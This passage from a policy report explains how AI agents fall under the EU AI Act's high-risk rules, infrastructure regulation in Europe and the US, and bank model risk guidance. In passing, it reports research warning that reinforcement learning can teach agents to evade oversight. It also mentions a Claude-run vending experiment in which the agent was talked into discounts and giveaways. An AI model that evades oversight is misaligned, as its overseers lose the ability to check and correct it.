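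The fullest official answer is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. That makes the system high-risk, particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what it can do. Ruling out such uses in the terms of service doesn't help if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

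Suppose a company sells an agent for "any office task". Its terms forbid use in hiring, but a video on its website shows a manager asking the agent to pick the best five of 200 applicants. Under the draft's approach, the agent is a high-risk system and the company is its provider. If the company removed the video and clearly excluded hiring in every document, it could keep the agent out of the category. The draft's general principles concern how the provider describes the product and do not require the agent to refuse when a customer asks it to rank applicants.

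A provider could argue that the draft stretches the Act. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, but the Commission in effect infers that intention from the provider's silence. The draft also separates intended purpose from foreseeable misuse, then uses foreseeability to help decide what the provider intended. However, Article 25 of the Act mentions a general-purpose system "which has not been classified as high-risk", which would be an odd phrase if such systems could never be high-risk. The Commission's reading also stops providers from escaping the rules by describing their products vaguely. It seems the better reading, but only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the matter.

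The guidelines will not be binding even when final, but in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), Jones Day expects market surveillance authorities to use them as a benchmark. The consultation closed on 23 July, and in September the European Commission's help page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still offered only the draft. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, says the Commission will adopt a final text by the end of 2026, but SRD Rechtsanwälte found no formal timetable.

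#### Several agents in one process

A builder might try to avoid the high-risk category by dividing the work among agents, so that one collects applications, another extracts qualifications, a third scores applicants and a fourth writes the shortlist. The draft guidelines treat such a combination as one system if the parts serve a high-risk purpose together, and Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) reports that the guidelines use agents as an example. According to the law firm Freshfields, a component can stay outside the category only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose. The agent that collects applications might meet this test, but the one that extracts qualifications probably would not, because the scores depend on what it extracts.

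This approach works best when one company designs the whole chain. If an employer instead connects agents from four vendors that don't know about each other, the combination could still be high-risk, but only the employer would be in a position to notice. The employer may also have become the provider by connecting the agents.

### When a customer becomes the provider

The Act places most high-risk duties on the provider, which is the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A company that develops an agent only for its own use is also a provider. A deployer, which uses a system under its own authority, has fewer duties.

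Article 25(1) makes a deployer, or any other third party, a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The change of purpose matters most for agents, because a customer can give an agent a new purpose without changing its software. If the vendor has consistently excluded hiring and an employer uses the agent to rank applicants anyway, the employer appears to become the provider of a high-risk system. Together, the article and the draft guidelines should always place the duties on either the vendor, if it left the use open, or the customer, if the vendor ruled it out.

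It is less clear how much a customer must do to change the purpose. An employer that builds a permanent hiring workflow on the agent has surely done so. A manager who pastes in three CVs one afternoon and asks which is strongest has arguably done the same, but it would be strange if that made the employer responsible for a full conformity assessment. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and the Omnibus also requires it to give guidance on the deployer duties in Article 26.

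A customer that becomes a provider needs information it is unlikely to have. Under Article 25(2), as amended by the Omnibus, the original provider must cooperate closely with the new one. It must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. The Omnibus also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

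The Omnibus lifts this duty if the original provider has stated plainly that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk one. A vendor that excludes hiring therefore keeps its agent out of the category and owes no help to an employer who ignores the exclusion. That is fair to the vendor, but it leaves the employer, who knows the least about the agent, to prove that it complies. In practice the employer would have to negotiate for the information, buy a different product or stop using the agent for hiring.

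Article 25(4) may soften this. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a system, model, tool or component for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The exception in Article 25(2) applies only to Article 25(2), so a customer that has become the provider could argue that its vendor still owes it a written agreement. The vendor would reply that this reading makes the exception pointless. A builder that openly makes a hiring agent on another company's model has an easier argument, because the model's developer is plainly a supplier and the AI Act therefore entitles the builder to such an agreement. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

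### Duties, dates and supervisors

The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of the data, write technical documentation, and build in automatic logging. It must give deployers usable instructions, design the system so that people can oversee it, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also have a quality management system and assess the high-risk system against these requirements before putting it on the market. The provider does this assessment itself for nearly all the uses in Annex III. Outside assessors are involved for biometric systems and some regulated products.

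The provider of a high-risk system must consider foreseeable misuse in its risk management, but such misuse does not bring a system into the high-risk category.

A deployer must follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses such a system at work, and a deployer must tell people when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them.

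Both the provider and the deployer must report serious incidents. The Act's definition includes death, serious damage to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deployer must inform the provider immediately and then the authorities. The provider normally has 15 days to report, with shorter deadlines for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. SB 53 has no equivalent of the deployer's duty, and its threshold for catastrophic harm is far higher. But the European reporting duties apply only to high-risk systems, so a coding agent that deletes a gym firm's database would normally trigger no report under the AI Act either.

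None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus delayed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The date for the uses listed in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date until their design changes significantly. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model by then, it can go on selling identical units. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The Commission's May draft gives the old cut-off of 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus has replaced.

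The rule about existing systems suits a machine manufactured to the same design for ten years. Builders change agents every few weeks, and model developers retire old versions. Replacing the model in a hiring agent looks like a significant change in design, since it can alter every ranking the agent produces, but the Omnibus does not address this. A builder that wanted to keep its exemption might keep an old model longer than is sensible.

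The AI Office, part of the Commission, has exclusive authority over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure. National authorities supervise most of the rest. If SpaceX offered its coding agent in Europe, the AI Office would supervise it when it ran on Grok, and a national authority would presumably supervise it when it ran on Claude. The Omnibus does not specify who supervises a product that lets the customer switch between the two. Deployers outside the provider's group remain under national supervision whichever model they use.

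### Four agents classified

The examples below assume that the builder rents its model and sells the agent in the EU for the stated purpose. The steps for each example are to check the product route, the Annex III list and the exemption, in that order, and then to identify the provider.

**An agent that screens job applicants** reads CVs, ranks the candidates and invites the top ten to interview. It is not a regulated product, but Annex III lists recruitment systems, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies that sell agents, also classes recruitment agents as high-risk. The exemption is unavailable because ranking people by their suitability for a job is profiling. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not change a system's purpose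 or area of use, so having a manager approve each invitation would not help. The builder is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

**An agent that writes and deploys code** is normally outside the high-risk category, because Annex III does not list software development. That changes if the customer also uses the agent to judge its programmers' performance, because the annex lists the monitoring and evaluation of workers. Writing part of a high-risk system does not make the agent high-risk, and the provider of the finished system is responsible for the code. Under the May draft, a builder that advertises its coding agent as able to do anything on a computer would find it harder to argue that the agent is outside the category. Nannini and colleagues say the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, may also apply where the agent's code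 goes into such products.

**An agent that runs procurement** compares suppliers, negotiates prices and places orders. The annex does not list buying goods from companies, however large the orders are. Two cases involving individuals are harder. The annex covers assessing a natural person's creditworthiness, which could include a financial check on a sole trader who wants payment in advance. It also covers selecting people for work, under a heading that mentions access to self-employment. If the Sacramento property firm had a branch in Lyon and its repair agent chose between self-employed plumbers, a plumber could argue that the agent was selecting people for work. The argument is stronger if the agent scores each plumber and allocates jobs by score than if it takes the cheapest quote.

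**An agent that tests network security** looks for weaknesses in a client's network and tries to break in through them. It is not a regulated product or a use listed in Annex III, whose infrastructure entry generally excludes cybersecurity tools. Of the four agents, this one has the skills closest to the unsupervised cyberattack in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, yet it is the most clearly outside the EU high-risk category. Annex III is meant to protect people from unfair or unsafe decisions about them, and an agent can break into a hospital's network without making a decision about anyone.

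The duties that already apply are light and nearly the same for all four. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the Omnibus clarifies that they need not guarantee any particular level. Article 5 bans certain practices, such as harmful manipulation. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and to mark generated content in a machine-readable form. For systems on the market before that date, the marking duty applies from 2 December 2026.

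| Agent | High-risk? | AI Act duties that already apply | Added on 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens job applicants | Yes | Staff training measures; applicants must know that they are chatting with an AI; no reading of emotions in interviews, except for medical or safety reasons | All provider and deployer duties |
| Writes and deploys code | Normally no | Staff training measures; disclosure and marking where Article 50 applies | Normally none |
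| Runs procurement | Normally no; arguable where it selects individuals or checks their credit | Staff training measures; suppliers' staff must know that they are dealing with an AI | None, or all of them in the arguable cases |
| Tests network security | No | Staff training measures; disclosure if it contacts people | None |

Security testers often telephone or write to a client's employees to see whether they will give away a password. As worded, the disclosure rule in Article 50 would require an agent that did this to be recognisable as an AI. The rule has an exception for systems that the law authorises to detect or prevent crime, but a private testing firm would struggle to use it.

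Data protection law also applies. For the hiring agent, Nannini and colleagues cite the limits on automated decisions in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. These limits are already in force, and they currently give a rejected applicant more protection than the AI Act does. They do little about an agent that misuses its access to a network.

### Whether accuracy, oversight and logging rules fit agents

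Two papers from 2026 consider whether an agent in the high-risk category could meet the duties once they take effect. *Regulating AI Agents*, by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, argues that the Act suits conventional AI much better than agents, because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries, a stable level of risk and a clear division of responsibility among the companies involved. Nannini and colleagues are more hopeful. They think the Act already addresses the main risks of agents in principle, and they set out twelve steps a provider could take to comply.

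#### Accuracy

The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust and to perform consistently. Gardhouse and colleagues find these measures conceptually ill-suited to agents, although robustness comes closest to what matters. Their example is a vending machine that Anthropic had Claude run in its office. Claude found and stocked products people wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who asked persistently, and lost money over the month. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices but then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

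The experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but the problem of measurement would remain. A test that scored each of Claude's replies separately could have missed a loss that built up over many reasonable-looking steps, and a good result in one office did not predict the result in another. A provider of a hiring agent could usefully measure how often the agent's rankings agree with those of experienced recruiters, but would learn little from that figure about whether the agent might email one applicant's file to another.

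However, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the method of measuring it to technical standards, so a standard could call for tests of whole tasks in realistic settings. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft standard on risk management has to take a system's autonomy into account. But when they wrote in April, most of the standards were still confidential working drafts, due for completion in the last quarter of 2026, so Nannini and colleagues could describe the subjects the standards cover but not their requirements.

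#### Oversight

Article 14 requires a provider to design the system so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it. The measures must be proportionate to the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this requirement ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. For example, an employer buys a hiring agent so that nobody has to read 5,000 applications. A manager who approves its shortlist of ten can't tell which of the other 4,990 the agent misread.

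The proportionality rule is a partial answer because it lets a provider choose where people should intervene. The agent could pause before it rejects anyone, or send a random sample of rejections to a recruiter. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to evade oversight if evasion helps it finish the task, and sampling does not solve that problem. They also want providers to restrict an agent's privileges outside the model, in ordinary software that the model cannot override. For example, the builder could let a hiring agent send email only to addresses in the applicant database. This seems the most useful suggestion in either paper for reducing large-scale harm, because it limits the damage whatever the agent tries to do. The Act's cybersecurity requirement arguably demands something similar, but only of high-risk systems, so it does not cover the agent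 that tests networks.

#### Logging and drift

High-risk systems must record events automatically so that others can trace what happened. A builder can easily record an agent's steps inside its own software, but the agent also calls tools that belong to other companies, and part of the record may be on their computers. Nannini and colleagues treat such chains of action as a separate difficulty, and they advise providers to start by listing all of the agent's outside actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects.

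Their strictest conclusion is that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the Act. Drift is gradual change in an agent's behaviour as it accumulates memory and adapts to feedback. The Act allows changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance, but a change the provider did not foresee may be a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment. If nobody can trace the drift, nobody can tell whether the agent needs one. A builder could avoid the problem by clearing the agent's memory between tasks or setting limits on what it may learn, though this would make the agent somewhat less useful.

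Even the more hopeful of the two papers finds that the law would keep some agents off the market. The papers disagree mainly about the remedy. Nannini and colleagues would have builders change their agents to fit the Act, while Gardhouse and colleagues think that policymakers must also change their approach. Gardhouse and colleagues point to responsibility scattered among many companies, regulators that check only occasionally, and a shortage of technical staff. They also find that the Act does relatively little to address malicious misuse and that the code of practice for general-purpose models does much more. This leaves the prevention of misuse largely to the model's developer.

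The Commission has not answered these criticisms in detail. It says in its answers on agents that the AI Office is following developments and has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security. The one small acknowledgement in the Omnibus is the code "Agentic AI", listed under emerging technologies in a new annex of codes that outside assessors use to state their expertise. The code will make no difference to a hiring agent, because the provider assesses its own product.

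### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado's law on automated decisions, which the legislature first passed in 2024 and later postponed, is narrower than the EU category. It concerns consequential decisions about individuals in fields such as employment, lending, housing, insurance and health care. Like the AI Act, it places duties on both the developer of a decision tool and the business that uses it, regardless of training compute. It would cover the hiring agent but not the coding agent, the security tester or a procurement agent that deals only with companies.

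South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines two approaches that California and Colorado take separately. It imposes duties for "high-impact" AI in listed fields, including hiring, loans, energy and drinking water, and separate safety duties for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the government set. The high-impact duties can apply to a company that builds a product on someone else's model. But the act's definitions appear to treat a firm that only uses such a product in its own work as a user, without the duties a European deployer would have. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

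## An agent in a power or water utility

The EU lists power and water supply as high-risk areas, and both have their own regulators in the United States. A utility's agent is therefore more likely than Cursor's to come under a binding rule. Much depends on whether the agent only advises control room staff or operates the equipment itself.

### An agent that reviews outages in California

One real deployment is at the California Independent System Operator (California ISO), which balances electricity supply and demand for about 80% of California. It is also the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, so it oversees other operators' networks as well as its own.

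Owners of power plants and transmission lines have to take them out of service for repairs. California ISO reviews their requests, because two outages that are harmless separately can overload the grid together. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that California ISO handles more than 500 new requests for power plants and 200 for transmission lines every day, with about 3,000 outages active at any time. Reviewing one day's outages takes about 40 hours of staff time.

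The software company OATI announced a pilot of Genie, its set of language-model agents, at California ISO in July 2025, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). Genie now runs in production. One agent reviews more than 500 of the next day's requests overnight in under eight minutes. It checks their modelling and market effect, compares them with past outages and flags anything unusual. Another agent answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third watches critical outages and warns staff when conditions change. Staff see the evidence for each recommendation and make the final decision. OATI built the agents as separate components so that it could check the results of each task, according to Latitude Media.

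Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, and his account draws on a conference talk by California ISO's Gopakumar Gopinathan. The account gives figures for speed but not accuracy, so it does not show how often Genie misses a dangerous combination of outages.

Genie does not switch anything on or off. An agent that does is still hypothetical here. In July 2026, though, the US Department of Energy funded a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution networks, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

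Suppose a storm brings down a power line in a town. A language-model agent works out which switches to open to isolate the damage and which to close so that a neighbouring line can supply the homes beyond it. The agent could be a planner, which gives these steps to a dispatcher who checks them and operates the switches, or an executor, which sends the commands itself. If the agent's record of where the repair crews are is out of date, the planner produces a bad plan that the dispatcher may catch, while the executor may send power through a line that someone is working on.

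Frontier laws do little about the risk that a utility's agent cuts off service by mistake, and even the model developer's risk assessment may leave it out. A long blackout could do enough harm to meet SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, but the definition also requires a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control. An agent that blacks out a city by mistake while doing its assigned job involves none of these.

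The model's developer may not know the agent exists. Khuhro reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, is exploring tools that run open-weight models on a utility's own computers when no outside connection is acceptable. This protects operational data but prevents the developer from monitoring the agent.

### When an agent is a "safety component" in the EU

Point 2 of Annex III to the EU AI Act covers AI systems that a provider intends as safety components in running electricity, gas, heating and water supplies, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. An agent working in a utility's control room is high-risk under this point only if it is such a safety component. The duties for these high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027.

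The Commission's May draft guidelines add that a system counts only if the organisation using it is a "critical entity" that a member state has designated under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify these entities. In May, many utilities had not yet been designated, according to the software vendor Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026).

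This condition is open to challenge because the directive defines critical infrastructure as assets necessary for an essential service, whether or not a state has designated their owner. The condition is also hard for vendors to apply. Operators need not disclose whether a state has designated them, and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in their procurement documents. A vendor that sells the same agent to ten utilities may not know which of them make it high-risk.

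The meaning of "safety component" is harder to settle. Under the definition the European Union adopted in July, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory preamble, is narrower, describing systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function.

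The planner may fall outside the category. In its list of examples, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* excludes a system that predicts outages and warns a control centre, whose staff can then switch loads. The Commission reasons that the system does not act by itself and is only one of several precautions. The list even excludes a forecast whose errors could affect grid stability, because the link to any harm is indirect.

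However, the list includes a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown, but excludes a very similar system whose findings a human operator checks. A vendor could cite the second example, and a regulator could cite the first. The planner is harder to exclude than a system that only issues warnings, because it tells the dispatcher exactly what to do.

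The executor is more likely to be high-risk. None of the Commission's examples has an AI system switching the grid, but the executor resembles one that the Commission classes as high-risk, a system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the lights. The Commission excludes a system that analyses traffic without triggering any change.

The July exclusion for efficiency software does not apply where a failure would endanger health and safety, as electrifying a line with a worker on it would. The executor's vendor therefore could not rely on the exclusion by arguing that the executor's purpose is to restore power faster.

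Recital 55 gives the vendor a better argument. If the utility relies on the executor to run the network, the network arguably needs it to function, so the executor is not the kind of additional safeguard the recital describes. On this reading, a utility could take its agent out of the category by depending on it more. That would be a strange result, and the traffic-light example suggests that the Commission does not read the recital so strictly. The text of the July amendment should also outweigh a recital.

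#### Tools used only for cybersecurity

According to Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. The Commission's example is a system that monitors a grid's communication network for intruders and alerts security staff. The system works independently of those that control the physical grid.

An agent that also responds to attacks is harder to classify. If it detects an intruder in a water company's network and disconnects a pump's controller, its purpose is still cybersecurity, but a false alarm could stop the water supply. The vendor would rely on the recital, while a regulator would rely on the July amendment about systems whose failure endangers health and safety. The regulator seems to have the stronger case because the agent can affect the physical supply, but the Commission's example does not settle the question.

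### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

European cybersecurity law already binds many utilities, whichever version of the agent they use. The NIS2 Directive generally covers medium-sized and large organisations in energy, drinking water and other important sectors. Member states had to apply it from 18 October 2024, although several were late.

Article 21 of NIS2 requires these organisations to manage the risks to their network and information systems through measures that include access control, incident handling, business continuity and supply-chain security. A utility must therefore decide what the agent's accounts can do and consider weaknesses at its direct suppliers, including the agent's vendor. Its managers must approve the measures and can be held liable if the utility breaks these rules. After a significant incident, the utility must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller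 notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification.

NIS2 has no specific duties for AI agents, and its recitals mention AI mainly as a way to detect and prevent attacks. Its duty to report incidents is clearest when an attacker hijacks the executor and cuts off a town. The duty is less clear when the executor chooses the wrong switch, because an "incident" must compromise data or the services of a network and information system. A regulator could argue that the mistake made a service unavailable, while the utility could argue that its computers worked normally.

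Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a designated operator must report a significant disruption of an essential service within 24 hours if it can, whether or not a cyberattack caused it. But this duty starts only ten months after the state tells the operator it has been designated.

The Cyber Resilience Act binds software manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. From that date, manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years.

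The vendor of the planner or the executor would have these duties if it supplied the agent as a software product. The Cyber Resilience Act would generally not apply if the agent were purely an online service that dispatchers used in a browser. The Act does cover remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer is responsible for that processing.

Under the July amendments, a high-risk agent that meets the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is deemed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. But a secure agent can still send the wrong command, and the vendor would still have to show that the agent was accurate enough and that people could oversee it.

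### American rules for the same agent

The main American infrastructure rules, which were not written for AI, regulate who may run a control room, how an operator protects its computers, and what happens when it changes equipment. Most apply to the operator, so the agent's vendor has duties only through its contract with the operator.

#### Electricity

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, which become mandatory when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. The standards bind users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, roughly the high-voltage network. They apply to California ISO but generally would not apply to the agent in the storm example, because federal law excludes local distribution. State commissions supervise most privately owned distribution companies, and the rules differ by state. Utility Dive's *AI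 in the Power Sector* reports that New York has audited utilities' use of AI and cited risk in "growing dependency".

If the same agent worked on the transmission network, whether NERC's main cybersecurity controls applied would depend partly on how quickly it could affect the grid. The central definition covers equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. The executor would probably meet this test, but Genie's overnight review probably would not, because staff have hours to notice a mistake before the outage begins.

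For systems that meet the test, the operator must control access, protect the network and report cyber incidents, with stricter requirements at more important sites. The supply-chain standard, CIP-013, requires a plan for the risks that vendors create, but it does not cover the contract terms or the vendor's compliance with them. An operator can therefore meet the standard without getting an enforceable promise about how the agent will behave.

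Other standards fit agents imperfectly. CIP-010 requires operators of more important systems to record what software is installed and authorise changes to it. If the agent uses a model hosted elsewhere, the model's developer could change it without changing anything on the operator's computers. CIP-007 requires logs of security events such as logins, but these logs would not show why an agent closed a switch. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

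A staffing rule may restrict the executor more than any of these. PER-003 requires reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities to fill their real-time operating positions with certified system operators, and NERC defines a system operator as an individual. A company therefore could not replace a certified operator with an agent, though the standard would allow the operator to supervise one, as people already supervise other automatic controls. The standard does not specify how many commands one person may supervise or how closely.

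These standards mainly regulate one company at a time. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes simulations in which the grid's overall performance began to decline as more operators used AI, and operators without it struggled to respond to the unexpected actions of those that had it. The simulations do not show that language-model agents would have the same effect. If such agents did, each operator could meet its own duties while the grid became less stable. A reliability coordinator is well placed to notice such instability, but none of the standards described here requires utilities to tell it which decisions their agents make.

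#### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the strictest limits on who may carry out an action. Under 10 CFR 50.54, a plant's licensee may let only licensed operators and supervised trainees manipulate the reactor's controls, and a language-model agent cannot hold an operator's licence. Equipment that indirectly affects the reactor's power may be operated only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.

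Other rules would apply before anyone connected the agent. Under 10 CFR 73.54, the licensee must protect computers that support safety, security and emergency preparedness against cyberattacks. Under 10 CFR 50.59, it must evaluate changes to the plant, and it needs the commission's approval if a change could, for example, cause a malfunction with a result that the plant's safety analysis has not considered. The licensee would find that hard to rule out for an agent whose mistakes nobody can list in advance. Few of these rules would apply to a planner that only scheduled office work, but one that changed safety procedures might need a full evaluation.

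Nuclear law can also bind the vendor. Under 10 CFR Part 21, companies that supply safety-related components must report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. If an agent were part of such a component, its vendor would have this federal reporting duty, which NERC's standards do not impose.

These provisions do not mention AI. An executive order of May 2025 directed the commission to revise its regulations wholesale, with final rules due in November 2026. The provisions described here predate that revision.

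#### Pipelines

After a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its fuel line in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration issued binding cybersecurity directives to operators of pipelines it had identified as critical. Those operators must separate control systems from office networks, restrict access, monitor for attacks and report incidents. The directives need regular renewal, and in November 2024 the agency proposed permanent rules.

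The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration's rules for pipeline control rooms, 49 CFR 192.631 for gas and 195.446 for hazardous liquids, require operators to define controllers' responsibilities, manage alarms and check certain changes to control systems. The rules define a controller as a qualified individual with authority and accountability for remote operations, so an agent could help a controller detect a leak but could not take over the controller's legal role. Neither rule sets tests for an AI system that recommends or carries out a shutdown.

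#### Drinking water

Water utilities face the lightest federal requirements. Section 1433 of the Safe Drinking Water Act requires community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to computers and automated systems. They must also prepare an emergency plan and review both every five years. An agent that controls pumps belongs in that assessment, but Section 1433 sets no minimum cybersecurity controls.

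The Environmental Protection Agency tried to go further in March 2023, when it told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Several states and water associations challenged the instruction in court, and the agency withdrew it in October.

The utility is still responsible for the water. If an agent adds too much chlorine, the federal limits apply just as if an employee had done it. States also require certified operators, under federal guidelines that cover people who make decisions affecting water quality. But the limits mostly take effect after something has gone wrong, and a small town's water company could give an agent control of its pumps without even the assessment that section 1433 requires of larger ones.

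### Guidance, and one state law on AI

American agencies have addressed AI in infrastructure mainly through advice. In December 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States and abroad published principles for using AI, including language models and agents, in operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment). They advise operators to consider whether they need AI for a task, ask vendors how their products use it, keep people involved in decisions and plan for it to fail safely.

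This advice suits the executor much better than the older cybersecurity rules do. For example, a cautious utility could let the agent propose steps but give it no means of sending commands. The guidance is voluntary, so a regulator could not fine a utility simply for ignoring it, though a court might consider it when deciding whether the utility took reasonable care.

The Department of Homeland Security's framework of November 2024 is also voluntary. It recommends responsibilities for AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators, so it addresses both suppliers and their customers. The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint considerations for AI in September 2024, which also create no new duties.

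Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is binding and does mention AI. It requires a deployer to develop a risk management policy when an AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility. The act appears to cover the executor but probably not the planner. The deployer writes the policy after deploying the system, so the act does not require a safety test before the agent's first command.

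| Sector | Binding rule | Who is bound | What it requires of an agent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU power and water | AI Act, Annex III point 2, from 2 December 2027 | Provider and deployer | Risk management, accuracy, human oversight and logs if the agent is a safety component | Many advisory agents, cybersecurity-only tools and, under the draft, operators without a designation |
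| EU power and water | NIS2, from 18 October 2024 | Operator | Secure access, supplier checks and incident reports | A test of whether the agent makes safe decisions |
| EU software products | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting from 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 | Manufacturer | Secure design, updates and vulnerability reports | Most pure online services; errors without a security flaw |
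| US high-voltage grid | NERC standards | Users, owners and operators | Certified people in real-time positions; security controls for systems with a rapid effect on the grid | Direct duties on vendors; rules on an agent's decisions |
| US local distribution | State rules, which vary | Usually the utility | Depends on the state | A federal reliability standard |
| US nuclear power | 10 CFR 50.54, 50.59 and 73.54; Part 21 | Licensee; also suppliers of safety-related components under Part 21 | Licensed people at the controls, evaluation of changes, protection against cyberattack | Specific tests for AI; vendor duties for ordinary office agents |
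| US pipelines | Security directives; 49 CFR 192.631 and 195.446 | Operator | Restricted access, incident reports and accountable human controllers | Direct duties on vendors; tests of AI recommendations |
| US drinking water | Safe Drinking Water Act, section 1433; water-quality limits; state certification | Water system | A risk assessment above 3,300 people served; compliance with quality limits | Federal minimum cybersecurity controls; assessments at the smallest systems |

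## Bank agents and Meta's personal agent under existing regulators

Like the regulators of power grids and nuclear plants, bank supervisors had rules long before any bank used an agent. American supervisors have a discipline called model risk management, which covers the mathematical models that banks rely on. In April 2026 the agencies that wrote the main guidance on it left agents out, though it seems a natural place to deal with them. Britain has no statute on AI agents. When Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, launched a personal agent called Muse there in November 2026, the regulators relied on general consumer, data protection and financial law.

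### How a US bank checks a model

Banks use models to estimate risks such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a payment is fraudulent. If the estimates are wrong, or staff use them for a purpose the designers did not intend, the bank can lose money for months before anyone notices.

Model risk management has three main parts. The bank keeps an inventory of its models, recording what each is for and who is responsible for it. People who did not build the model validate each model by checking its reasoning, data and results. The bank then monitors each model in use, because customers and fraudsters change their behaviour.

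Validation includes comparing predictions with what happened. If a fraud model gave each of 1,000 payments a 2% chance of being fraudulent, about 20 should have been fraudulent. If 90 were, the model is badly underestimating the risk.

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets uses an agent to resolve failed payments and correct credit files. A customer writes that her $1,900 rent payment never arrived and that the bank wrongly reported her as a late payer. The agent reads her account history, gets a score from the bank's fraud model, resends the payment and corrects the record the bank sends to the credit bureaus.

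The agent is harder to validate than the fraud model because it produces a series of actions, and later events may not show which of them were right. The bank could run the agent on a few thousand old cases and compare its actions with those of experienced staff. The bank would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the underlying model.

### The 2026 guidance excludes agents

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, revised the guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces the main guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models that banks use to combat money laundering.

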